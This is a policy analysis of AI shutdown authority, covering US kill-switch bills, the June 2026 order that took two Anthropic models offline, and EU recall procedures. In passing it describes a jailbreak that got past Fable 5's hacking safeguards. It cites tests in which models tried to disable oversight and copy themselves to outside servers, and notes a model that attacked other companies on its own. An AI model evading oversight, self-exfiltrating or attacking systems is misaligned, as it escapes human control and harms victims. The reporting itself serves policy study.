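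Whether the bill applies may also depend on which model was responsible. Roll Call reported that the agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model that the company had not yet released. Broadband Breakfast interprets the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to third parties, which would exclude the unreleased model. The text is less clear, because offering a system to third parties is part of the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. A company that qualifies through its commercial products may therefore owe the same duties for expensive models that it uses only internally. The Secretary could settle this by rule, but could not remove the exclusion for testing, because the rulemaking power does not extend to the definition of an incident.

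Developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests, and without the exclusion they would do so less, because any finding could lead to a shutdown order. But the exclusion also means that some of the evidence for the bill would not count under the bill. Hamza Chaudhry of FLI, which supports the bill, cited controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. A narrower exclusion could protect companies only until a test affects someone outside it.

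Timing may explain the poor fit. The draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so the drafters probably did not have it in mind. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after the disclosure with the exclusion still in it.

In the Anthropic case, the government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. This was a serious weakness, but it also does not obviously match any of the four kinds of incident.

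### After the order

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify users, and confirm to the Secretary that it had complied. CISA would then have to verify compliance, for example by an audit or an on-site inspection. The preservation rule makes sense because investigators need the weights to find out what went wrong. But it also prevents a company from deleting a model it considers too dangerous to keep, and the bill adds no duty to protect the preserved copy from theft.

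The company would have 48 hours to petition the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to respond. If the Secretary did not respond in that time, the petition would fail automatically. The order would stay in force throughout. The company would also have 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the order.

The judges might have little to review, because the bill does not require the Secretary to give the company written reasons or evidence. It requires a report to Congress on the determination and the actions ordered, but sets no deadline.

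The order would also have no expiry date, and the bill states no conditions for lifting it. If the company fixed the fault after three months, the deadlines for both the petition and the court case would have passed, and the Secretary would have no express duty to review the order. The company could argue that the order was no longer proportionate to the "immediacy" of the incident, but a court would have to agree to hear the argument. An order that officials can issue on the day of an emergency should expire unless they justify it again.

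The Secretary would not have to weigh the harm a shutdown would cause before ordering one. The bill requires the Secretary to consider critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but an individual order has to be proportionate only to the incident. Nothing in the text would expressly stop the Secretary from shutting down a model that an electricity company depended on.

Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions, after notice and the opportunity for a hearing. The larger fine equals the daily revenue of a system that earns $7.3 billion a year. A company with a more profitable system could in theory make more money by paying the fine than by complying, so the Attorney General's power to seek a court order enforcing the law may be the more important sanction.

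### Open-weight models

The bill deals with open weights only indirectly, by directing the Secretary, when updating the definitions, to consider how companies make weights available. It would probably not cover a company that only published weights, because a download is not much like a programming interface or a hosted service.

A company that published a model's weights and also sold access to the model would be in a harder position, because the bill requires a means to "shut down such technology" and does not limit this to copies the company controls. The early wording of SB 1047 had the same problem, which California's legislators solved by adding a reference to control. A similar reference would solve it here. Without one, a court would probably still read the duty as covering only the company's own service, since no company could shut down copies that others hold.

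### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is mostly about published safety frameworks, audits and incident reports, but its eighth section would give the government the power to stop a model. It would apply to any developer, whatever its revenue, that has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act |
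|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | A listed incident has occurred | An "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Internal use and development | Unclear | Included |
| Reasons | Report to Congress | Written statement to the company and Congress |
| Company's first challenge | Petition within 48 hours, answer within 5 days | Request for a hearing within 10 days, ruling within 30 days |
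| Court review | Available at once | Only after a final order, except for constitutional claims |
| Expiry | None | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable |
| Switch required in advance | Yes | No |
| Maximum penalty for defying an order | $20 million a day | $10 million a day per violation; up to 10 years in prison if wilful |

The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The Secretary of Commerce could therefore act on the biological-weapon discovery before anybody had died. The Secretary could also have acted on the model that attacked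 Hugging Face if there was good reason to expect damage on this scale. A model that breaks into other companies by itself might well meet that test, although one break-in would not prove it.

The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A risk can be present today even if the disaster is years away, so "imminent" is a weaker requirement than it seems. A cautious Secretary would look for urgency anyway, but the definition does not clearly require it.

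The bill sets stricter requirements for evidence. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, a final order must include a technical assessment that uses them. At a hearing, the Secretary must show the company the information behind the order and bears the burden of justifying it. Commerce would also have a source of warnings besides the companies, because the largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verifier. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a verifier who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

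In an emergency, the Secretary could skip most of this process and issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, without prior notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it. The order would lapse after 45 days at most. Until a final order replaced it, no court could suspend it unless the company claimed that the law itself was unconstitutional. A mistaken order could deprive a company of its main product for six weeks, which is a long time. The AI Kill Switch Act is better on this point, although its orders could last indefinitely.

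A final order would need a new written finding every 90 days, and the Secretary would have to lift it once the risk had passed. The order could also be partial. For example, Commerce could let a company keep serving customers through its own website but forbid it to publish the model's weights, because an order can do little about an open-weight model after its weights are published.

Orders would extend to fine-tuned and otherwise modified versions of a model, and to later models that learned substantially from its outputs. This would stop a company from relaunching the same model under a new name. An order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them, so a person who had already downloaded the weights and worked alone could go on using them. A hospital that runs its own fine-tuned copy is a borderline case, because it is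 unclear whether its licence from the developer would make them partners in deploying the model.

The two bills could complement each other, because the FRONTIER Act has the better procedure but does not require companies to have a working switch. As written, however, they conflict. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through that Act, unless another law expressly referred to the relevant section of the Act. The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to it. Homeland Security could argue that its order responded to a past incident rather than a future risk, but the main reason to shut down a model after an incident is to prevent another one.

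The FRONTIER Act would also bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could probably still require a shutdown switch, but probably not verification by outside auditors, which was the more valuable part of what California's panel proposed in November.

### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* recommended that the federal government be able to block or deter the deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, while avoiding overly broad powers. In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*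 (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

Requiring a court order first protects companies from an official who acts on poor evidence or for political reasons. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this after what happened in June. The requirement causes delay, though perhaps not much, because American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. Proof is a greater difficulty, because the government may know very little on the first day of an incident and most of the evidence will be on the company's own servers. To deal with both problems, a law could let an official issue an order that expires within days unless a judge confirms it. None of these proposals quite does this.

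In November the company's chief executive went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing that the government be able to block risky training and that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei argued that the risk of losing control depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Both measures would apply before an incident, and the waiting period would apply even if no one had found a particular danger. Neither would address a model that already had customers. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the proposals had met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

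### The case against a kill switch and the sponsors' case for it

Lisa Klaassen and Frazier published their criticism in Lawfare, an online journal of national security law, when the idea of a kill switch was popular. They cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. They complain that lawmakers have left the essentials of a kill switch unclear, which is only partly true of the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill names the official who decides and lists the incidents that justify an order, although one category is far too loose. But it never defines a shutdown or states which copies a shutdown includes.

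The Washington Examiner's July 2026 opinion article *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* opposes the whole idea of a kill switch. It opens with an imagined AI that has disabled air traffic control and locked its operators out of its servers. The operators' switch might not work in that situation, which is a reason to test it and to build a second one elsewhere. A working switch can also do damage, because a hacker or careless official with access to it could stop a widely used model and disrupt every business that relied on it. Graduated measures reduce this risk but do not remove it, and the bill would be stronger if it required companies to secure the switch.

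The sponsors respond that without the bill, the government would have to improvise. Lieu's office points out that companies have no duty to maintain a working way to intervene, and that the government had to make awkward use of an export law in June. Lieu argues that officials need "clear authority and process", and his office says the graduated measures would match the response to the severity of an incident. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, also sees a commercial benefit. He argues that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that customers will trust AI agents sooner if somebody can stop them.

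The point about improvisation is persuasive, because the government has shown that it will stop a model even without a law written for the purpose. If these bills were rejected, officials could still try again under whatever powers they could find, with only the safeguards that came with those powers. Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a required shutdown capability. The poll is weaker evidence for the bill, because voters can want companies to have that capability without wanting the Secretary of Homeland Security to control it.

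### Prospects in Congress

Neither bill has become law. At the end of November 2026, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, and the bill's last recorded step is referral to two other committees on the day it was introduced. Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

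Lieu wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before that happens. If he does not, the bill's prospects in the House may improve, because Democrats will control the chamber from January and elected Lieu as their caucus chair, the fourth-ranking post among House Democrats, on 18 November. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on testing, audits and disclosure. He has said that federal standards should be a minimum that states can exceed, while the FRONTIER Act as introduced takes the opposite approach. Trahan moved towards Lieu's position on 19 November with an outline that would keep more protective state laws and override only weaker ones, but had not published new bill text by the end of the month.

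That change could reduce support elsewhere. Londono (2026) assessed a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The paper argued that a federal law would help only if it replaced the patchwork of state rules. Any bill also needs the President's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects the administration's preference for light regulation to limit what the new Congress can enact. The White House may accept a power to order shutdowns more easily than audits or licences, since the President's own cabinet would hold that power.

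## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The two House bills would create a power that the government had already improvised. On 12 June 2026, nearly six weeks before the bills were introduced, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

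### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards might therefore be able to use hacking skills that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

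Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the discovery to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

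| Date and US Eastern time | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the new model | An administration official |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials phone Anthropic and give it 90 minutes to take both models down | A source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Commerce's letter arrives | Anthropic; press reports agree within minutes |
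| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access | Press reports |
| 15 June | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at Commerce | An Anthropic spokesperson |
| 26 June | A second letter frees Mythos 5 for listed organisations | The letter, seen by reporters |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls | Commerce and Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The two sides disagree about the hours before the first letter. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blames the company for not taking the problem seriously, while a source close to Anthropic says that it received no details and never refused to fix anything. The source does not claim that Anthropic took the models down within 90 minutes, and it clearly did not, since users still had access that evening. A source close to the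 company also told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and met no objection. This makes the deadline look abrupt, though officials could hardly have objected to a jailbreak that nobody had found yet.

Anthropic complied less than five hours after receiving the binding order. The shutdown evidently extended to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, since Anthropic later had to restore access there too. This is good evidence that a willing developer can stop a hosted model on the same day. It is weaker evidence about harder cases, because Fable had been public for only three days and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Anthropic also only had to cut off users, so the shutdown doesn't show whether it could stop copies running on somebody else's machines.

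### An export licence used as a shutdown order

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The June letter, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), applied "until further notice" and threatened civil and criminal penalties.

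Reports differ on whether the letter gave a reason. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in iTnews, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern. The Bloomberg article in the News Times reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. The letter probably stated the conclusion that the law requires but not the facts behind it.

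US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French student in Boston and Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It could have applied for licences, but not realistically for every foreign user of a mass-market product. As a result, Americans also lost access, although the order did not formally restrict them. In European terms, the effect resembled a recall more than a withdrawal, because customers already had the product.

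The order was also too narrow. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, it could have complied in full while an American criminal kept using the jailbreak. Both problems come from using export control law, which restricts access by nationality, to address a faulty safeguard that people of any nationality could exploit.

The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies the letter's two legal grounds as a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The regulation concerns particular countries, whereas the order applied worldwide. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the technology is not transferred, and Fable users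 never receive the weights.

The government could defend its reading in two ways. First, it could argue that foreigners might copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this argument weak, because BIS has said that potential access to technology alone does not count as releasing it. Second, it could argue that some of the answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as information needed to carry out a cyberattack. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses this theory and considers the order's legal framework at least plausible. The second argument is better, but it supports blocking only the dangerous answers, unless the safeguards were so poor that nothing short of blocking the whole model would work.

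### How serious the jailbreak was

On 12 June Anthropic said the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had exposed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which is more worrying than the first statement implied. But it also reported that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the technique gave attackers nothing they could not easily get elsewhere.

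Anthropic had an interest in the result of those tests, but it also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her, and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with what the report contained. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter asking Commerce to lift the restrictions. The letter is weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, because most signatories had probably not seen the report.

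The government's public evidence is thin. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, but this was a description, not a test result. At a House hearing in July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body. Anthropic says researchers from the same centre tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Kessler's and Anthropic's statements are hard to reconcile without seeing the assessments.

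There is still a respectable case for the order. The warning came from a company that stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered, and Anthropic itself had stressed how dangerous the model's hacking skills were. Officials could not know within a day how far the jailbreak went. Shutting off a hosted model is also reversible, while nobody can take back what an attacker has already learned or stolen. Officials say they first asked for a voluntary pause. One said the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

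This argument justifies a few days offline better than eighteen. It also applies better to Fable than to Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations could use. An older dispute may explain why the order covered both. The administration had approved 111 organisations for access to an earlier version of Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. The letter's language about foreign intelligence fits a concern about who had access to Mythos much better than a concern about a jailbreak.

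Some critics suspected retaliation, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military uses of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But in the same month the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. This suggests that officials were worried about powerful models in general, although the request to OpenAI was much milder than the order to Anthropic.

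### What customers lost

The best-documented complaint comes from Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It sued the government on 23 June. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". No court tested this claim, and it is probably exaggerated. Legion lost Fable after three days, could still use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and had competitors who lost Fable too.

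The order was meant to improve security, but it interrupted an ally's safety testing. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to the two models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

For most businesses, the burden was probably finding and replacing the models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, warned that software might call Fable under another name or automatically adopt a developer's latest model. Customers had to find and reroute these connections, and might need to check the substitute before relying on it. If the hospital's discharge software had switched automatically to Fable, somebody would have had to check that the replacement still got the doses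 right.

### How access came back

The letter of 26 June let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom may have been needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because Anthropic could say exactly who would use it.

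Commerce lifted the controls on both models four days later, subject to conditions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists them from a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models. The order thus led to commitments about future models that no statute required. Anthropic made them while its main new product was offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

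Anthropic also changed Fable before it returned. It added a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that this blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often, and these went to Opus 4.8 instead. This fix suggests that a lighter order might have worked from the start, with Anthropic sending all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the classifier and leaving the rest of Fable running. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) makes a similar proposal, under which a narrow jailbreak would lead to a patch and monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order.

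### A power without a deadline or a judge

Kessler told the House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. BIS does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments for an is-informed letter, although they do review licence applications. The letter also had no expiry date. Rasser wants Congress to require an emergency review within 72 hours and a written determination within 30 days, with orders lapsing if officials miss a deadline. Neither the 30-day limit nor the FRONTIER Act's 45 days would have shortened the June shutdown. The 72-hour review might have, because an independent reviewer would have had to compare Amazon's findings with what other models could already do.

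A court could have supplied some of this scrutiny, but Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Anthropic was not a party to the suit and negotiated instead. It therefore remains undecided whether using a hosted model counts as an export, and Commerce can again claim that it does. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

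Using those tools again could weaken them. European lawmakers called Washington's power a kill switch and said it was a reason to develop their own AI. Lawfare reports that the Japanese lab Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk, and that the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers worldwide to use open-weight models. If many customers do, future orders will affect fewer users.

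## How EU authorities withdraw and recall AI systems

European authorities can take an AI product off the market without relying on an export law. The AI Act treats AI systems as products, and EU law has long let national authorities order unsafe products withdrawn from sale or recalled from users. The Act adapts that procedure to software, with deadlines and a way for other countries to object, both of which the US order of June 2026 lacked. The European procedure is slower, though, and many of the rules it is meant to enforce do not apply yet.

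### What the words mean for software

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) governs market surveillance for goods such as toys and radio equipment. It defines a recall as a measure aimed at "the return of a product that has already been made available" to the end user. If a toy has a loose battery, a withdrawal removes it from shops and warehouses, and a recall gets it back from the families who bought it.

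An earlier European Parliament draft of the AI Act, reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, defined recall only as return to the provider. Returning software achieves little, because a customer can send back one copy and keep another. The final definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, adds "taking out of service or disabling the use" of a system. This is the most important change from ordinary product law, because it lets a provider carry out a recall by switching the system off remotely. The definition of withdrawal hardly changed.

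If the hospital runs its discharge software on its own machines, someone there has to take it out of service, unless the company built in a licence check that can disable it remotely. The Act does not require such a check; Article 14 requires only that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it.

The definitions of withdrawal and recall both cover any measure "aiming" at the result, so a recall that misses some copies is still a recall. Toy recalls are also incomplete, since some families never hear about the fault. But a missed copy of an AI system, unlike a missed toy, can be used to make more copies.

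For physical goods, a recall usually costs the manufacturer far more than a withdrawal. The provider of a hosted system can do both in minutes, and most of the burden falls on customers who lose a tool they rely on. This could make recalls too tempting. Tartaro's *Recall and Withdrawal of AI systems* adapts an international standard on consumer product recalls to AI and treats both measures, whether temporary or permanent, as a last resort. The AI Act does not give correction priority over them, but the 2019 regulation, which also applies to AI systems, requires authorities to act proportionately.

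The AI Act's definition of recall covers only systems supplied to deployers, and people who use a system privately are not deployers. On its own, the definition would exclude a companion chatbot that people use at home. The gap is probably small, because the 2019 regulation's definition includes consumers, and a ban on supplying a hosted chatbot ends access for all users. For an app that consumers have downloaded, however, the 2019 definition provides only for "return", which is the wrong remedy.

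### Article 79, step by step

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, a case starts when a national market surveillance authority has sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. A complaint, which anybody can make, or a provider's report of a serious incident may prompt the case. Under the 2019 regulation, a product presents a risk if it could do harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. That regulation also protects consumers' interests, the environment and public security, but a system that threatened only those would not qualify under the AI Act.

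The authority then evaluates whether the system complies with the Act, paying particular attention to vulnerable groups. If fundamental rights are at risk, it must also involve the national bodies that protect them. For high-risk systems, Article 74 of the Act gives the authority full access to the provider's documentation and training data. It can see the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other methods have proved insufficient. The Act sets no deadline for the evaluation, which may well take longer than any other step.

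If the system breaks the rules, the authority must "without undue delay" order the relevant operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets the deadline, which can be up to 15 working days or any shorter limit in other EU product law. Except in urgent cases, Article 18 of the 2019 regulation gives the operator at least ten working days to be heard before the order. Operators include importers, distributors and deployers as well as providers, so an authority could order a hospital to stop using a system whose provider had gone bankrupt.

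The operator must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not only those in the country that gave the order. If the problem extends beyond that country, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states what it found and ordered.

If the operator does not do enough in time, the authority must take provisional measures itself. It can ban or restrict the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. It must then notify the Commission and the other member states without undue delay. The notice must include the operator's arguments and identify the kind of breach. *Article 79* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists four kinds: a prohibited practice, a failure to meet the high-risk requirements, a flaw in the technical standards that the provider followed, and a breach of the transparency rules.

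Other national authorities and the Commission have three months from receiving the notice to object, or 30 days if the case involves a prohibited practice. If none of them objects, the measure counts as justified, and authorities across the EU must restrict the system too.

If somebody objects to a national measure, Article 81 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consult the authority and the company and decide within six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Both periods run from the original notice, so if an objection comes at the end of the third month, the Commission has only three months left to decide. If the Commission approves the measure, every member state must restrict the system. If it rejects the measure, the state that imposed it must lift it. If the fault lies in a technical standard, the Commission also starts a separate procedure for that standard.

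The national measure applies during this process. Other countries can act before it ends, because under the 2019 regulation their authorities must presume that a product is non-compliant once one authority has decided so, unless their own investigation shows otherwise. They can also use the first authority's evidence without further formalities.

### A hiring system in six countries

Suppose a Finnish company starts selling a recruitment system in January 2028, after the high-risk rules for hiring have begun to apply. Employers in Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Germany use it on the company's servers. The system marks down applicants with gaps in their work history, which disadvantages women returning from maternity leave. The company never examined its training data for this kind of bias. An applicant in Riga is the first to complain about the ranking.

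| Date | Event | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2028 | The Latvian authority receives the complaint and starts an evaluation | None |
| 4 September 2028 | After hearing the company, it finds a breach and orders a correction | At most 15 working days to comply |
| 25 September 2028 | The time runs out; the company has only added a warning to its instructions | None for the authority's next step, except "all appropriate" measures |
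| 4 October 2028 | Latvia bans new sales, orders the company to disable the system for Latvian employers, and notifies the Commission and other states | Notice "without undue delay" |
| 20 December 2028 | The Finnish authority objects | Three months from the notice, to 4 January 2029 |
| 4 April 2029 | Last day for the Commission's decision | Six months from the notice |

Latvian employers lose the system nearly four months after the complaint. In the other five countries, employers could in theory go on using it for another six months. This is the slowest route, and it requires the company to disobey the September order and someone to object to Latvia's measure. If the company had obeyed the order, it would have had to correct the system in all six countries by 25 September. If nobody had objected, Latvia's measure would have counted as justified in early January. The Lithuanian authority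 could also have relied on Latvia's finding in October and stopped the system in Lithuania.

For a practice that the Act prohibits, the objection period would have ended in early November 2028 and the Commission would have had to decide by early December. In either case, the procedure does not reopen applications that the system has already rejected.

In this example of a hosted product, the ban on new sales is the withdrawal, and disabling existing accounts is the recall. A withdrawal alone would have let every current customer keep using the system to rank applicants.

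### Misclassified, compliant and badly documented systems

Some providers in sensitive fields may classify their own products as not high-risk. For example, a company might say that its recruitment software only puts CVs into a common format. Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that doubts the classification can check it and order the provider to meet the high-risk rules by a deadline the authority sets. If the provider fails to act, the authority takes provisional measures and starts the same EU-wide procedure. The provider also faces fines for missing the deadline and for misclassifying a system to get around the rules.

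Article 80 has no 15-day limit. This is partly sensible, since no company can set up proper risk management and documentation in three weeks, but the product may stay on sale in the meantime. Authorities may also struggle to find the cases. They can search the EU database of AI systems, but the EU's amending regulation of July 2026, known as the Digital Omnibus, reduced what providers of such systems must register there. A provider must still keep its written assessment and hand it over on request, which helps only if the authority already has a reason to ask.

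A high-risk system can also meet every requirement and still be dangerous. This can easily happen because many of the requirements concern the provider's methods, such as how it manages data and documents its work, and good methods can still produce a bad system. The European Commission's *Article 82* lets an authority require measures to remove the risk. It mentions neither withdrawal nor recall, but "all appropriate measures" is probably broad enough to include both. The member state must immediately inform the others. The Commission, which has no fixed deadline, must decide whether the measure is justified and may propose a different one. A company that has followed the rules might reasonably complain about this uncertainty, but without this power a dangerous product would stay on sale because the rules did not cover the danger.

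Article 83 covers other formal faults besides a missing or improper CE mark. The European Commission lists a missing or incorrect declaration of conformity (the document in which a provider vouches for its product), a missing registration, the lack of a required representative in the EU, and unavailable technical documentation. If a fault persists, the authority can order a recall without showing that the system is dangerous, and the article has no procedure for other states to object. A recall over one missing form would be hard to defend as proportionate. But a missing document is much easier to prove than discrimination, so Article 83 may be the quickest way to stop a doubtful system whose provider won't cooperate.

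Ideally, the provider acts before any authority does. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk system to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately if it has reason to think the system breaks the Act. The provider must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities. Article 20 sets the condition for acting in law, whereas SB 1047 would have let a company write its own conditions for a shutdown. But the provider still chooses between a correction and a recall, and if it earns money from the system, it has a financial reason to prefer a correction.

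### What applies in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 79 to 83 unchanged but postponed most of the high-risk rules, including the provider's own duty to act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20* shows.

| Rules for AI systems | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Most prohibited practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Authorities' powers in Articles 79 to 83; transparency rules | 2 August 2026 |
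| Bans on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk rules for listed uses such as hiring, including Article 20 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, including Article 20 | 2 August 2028 |
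| High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

If the Latvian complaint arrived today, the authority could find that the recruitment system put fundamental rights at risk, but probably not that it broke the AI Act. Without a breach, it could not give an order under Article 79. Article 82 covers dangerous systems that comply with the Act, but only if they are high-risk, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is among the postponed provisions. The authority would probably have to leave the case to those who enforce equality or data protection law.

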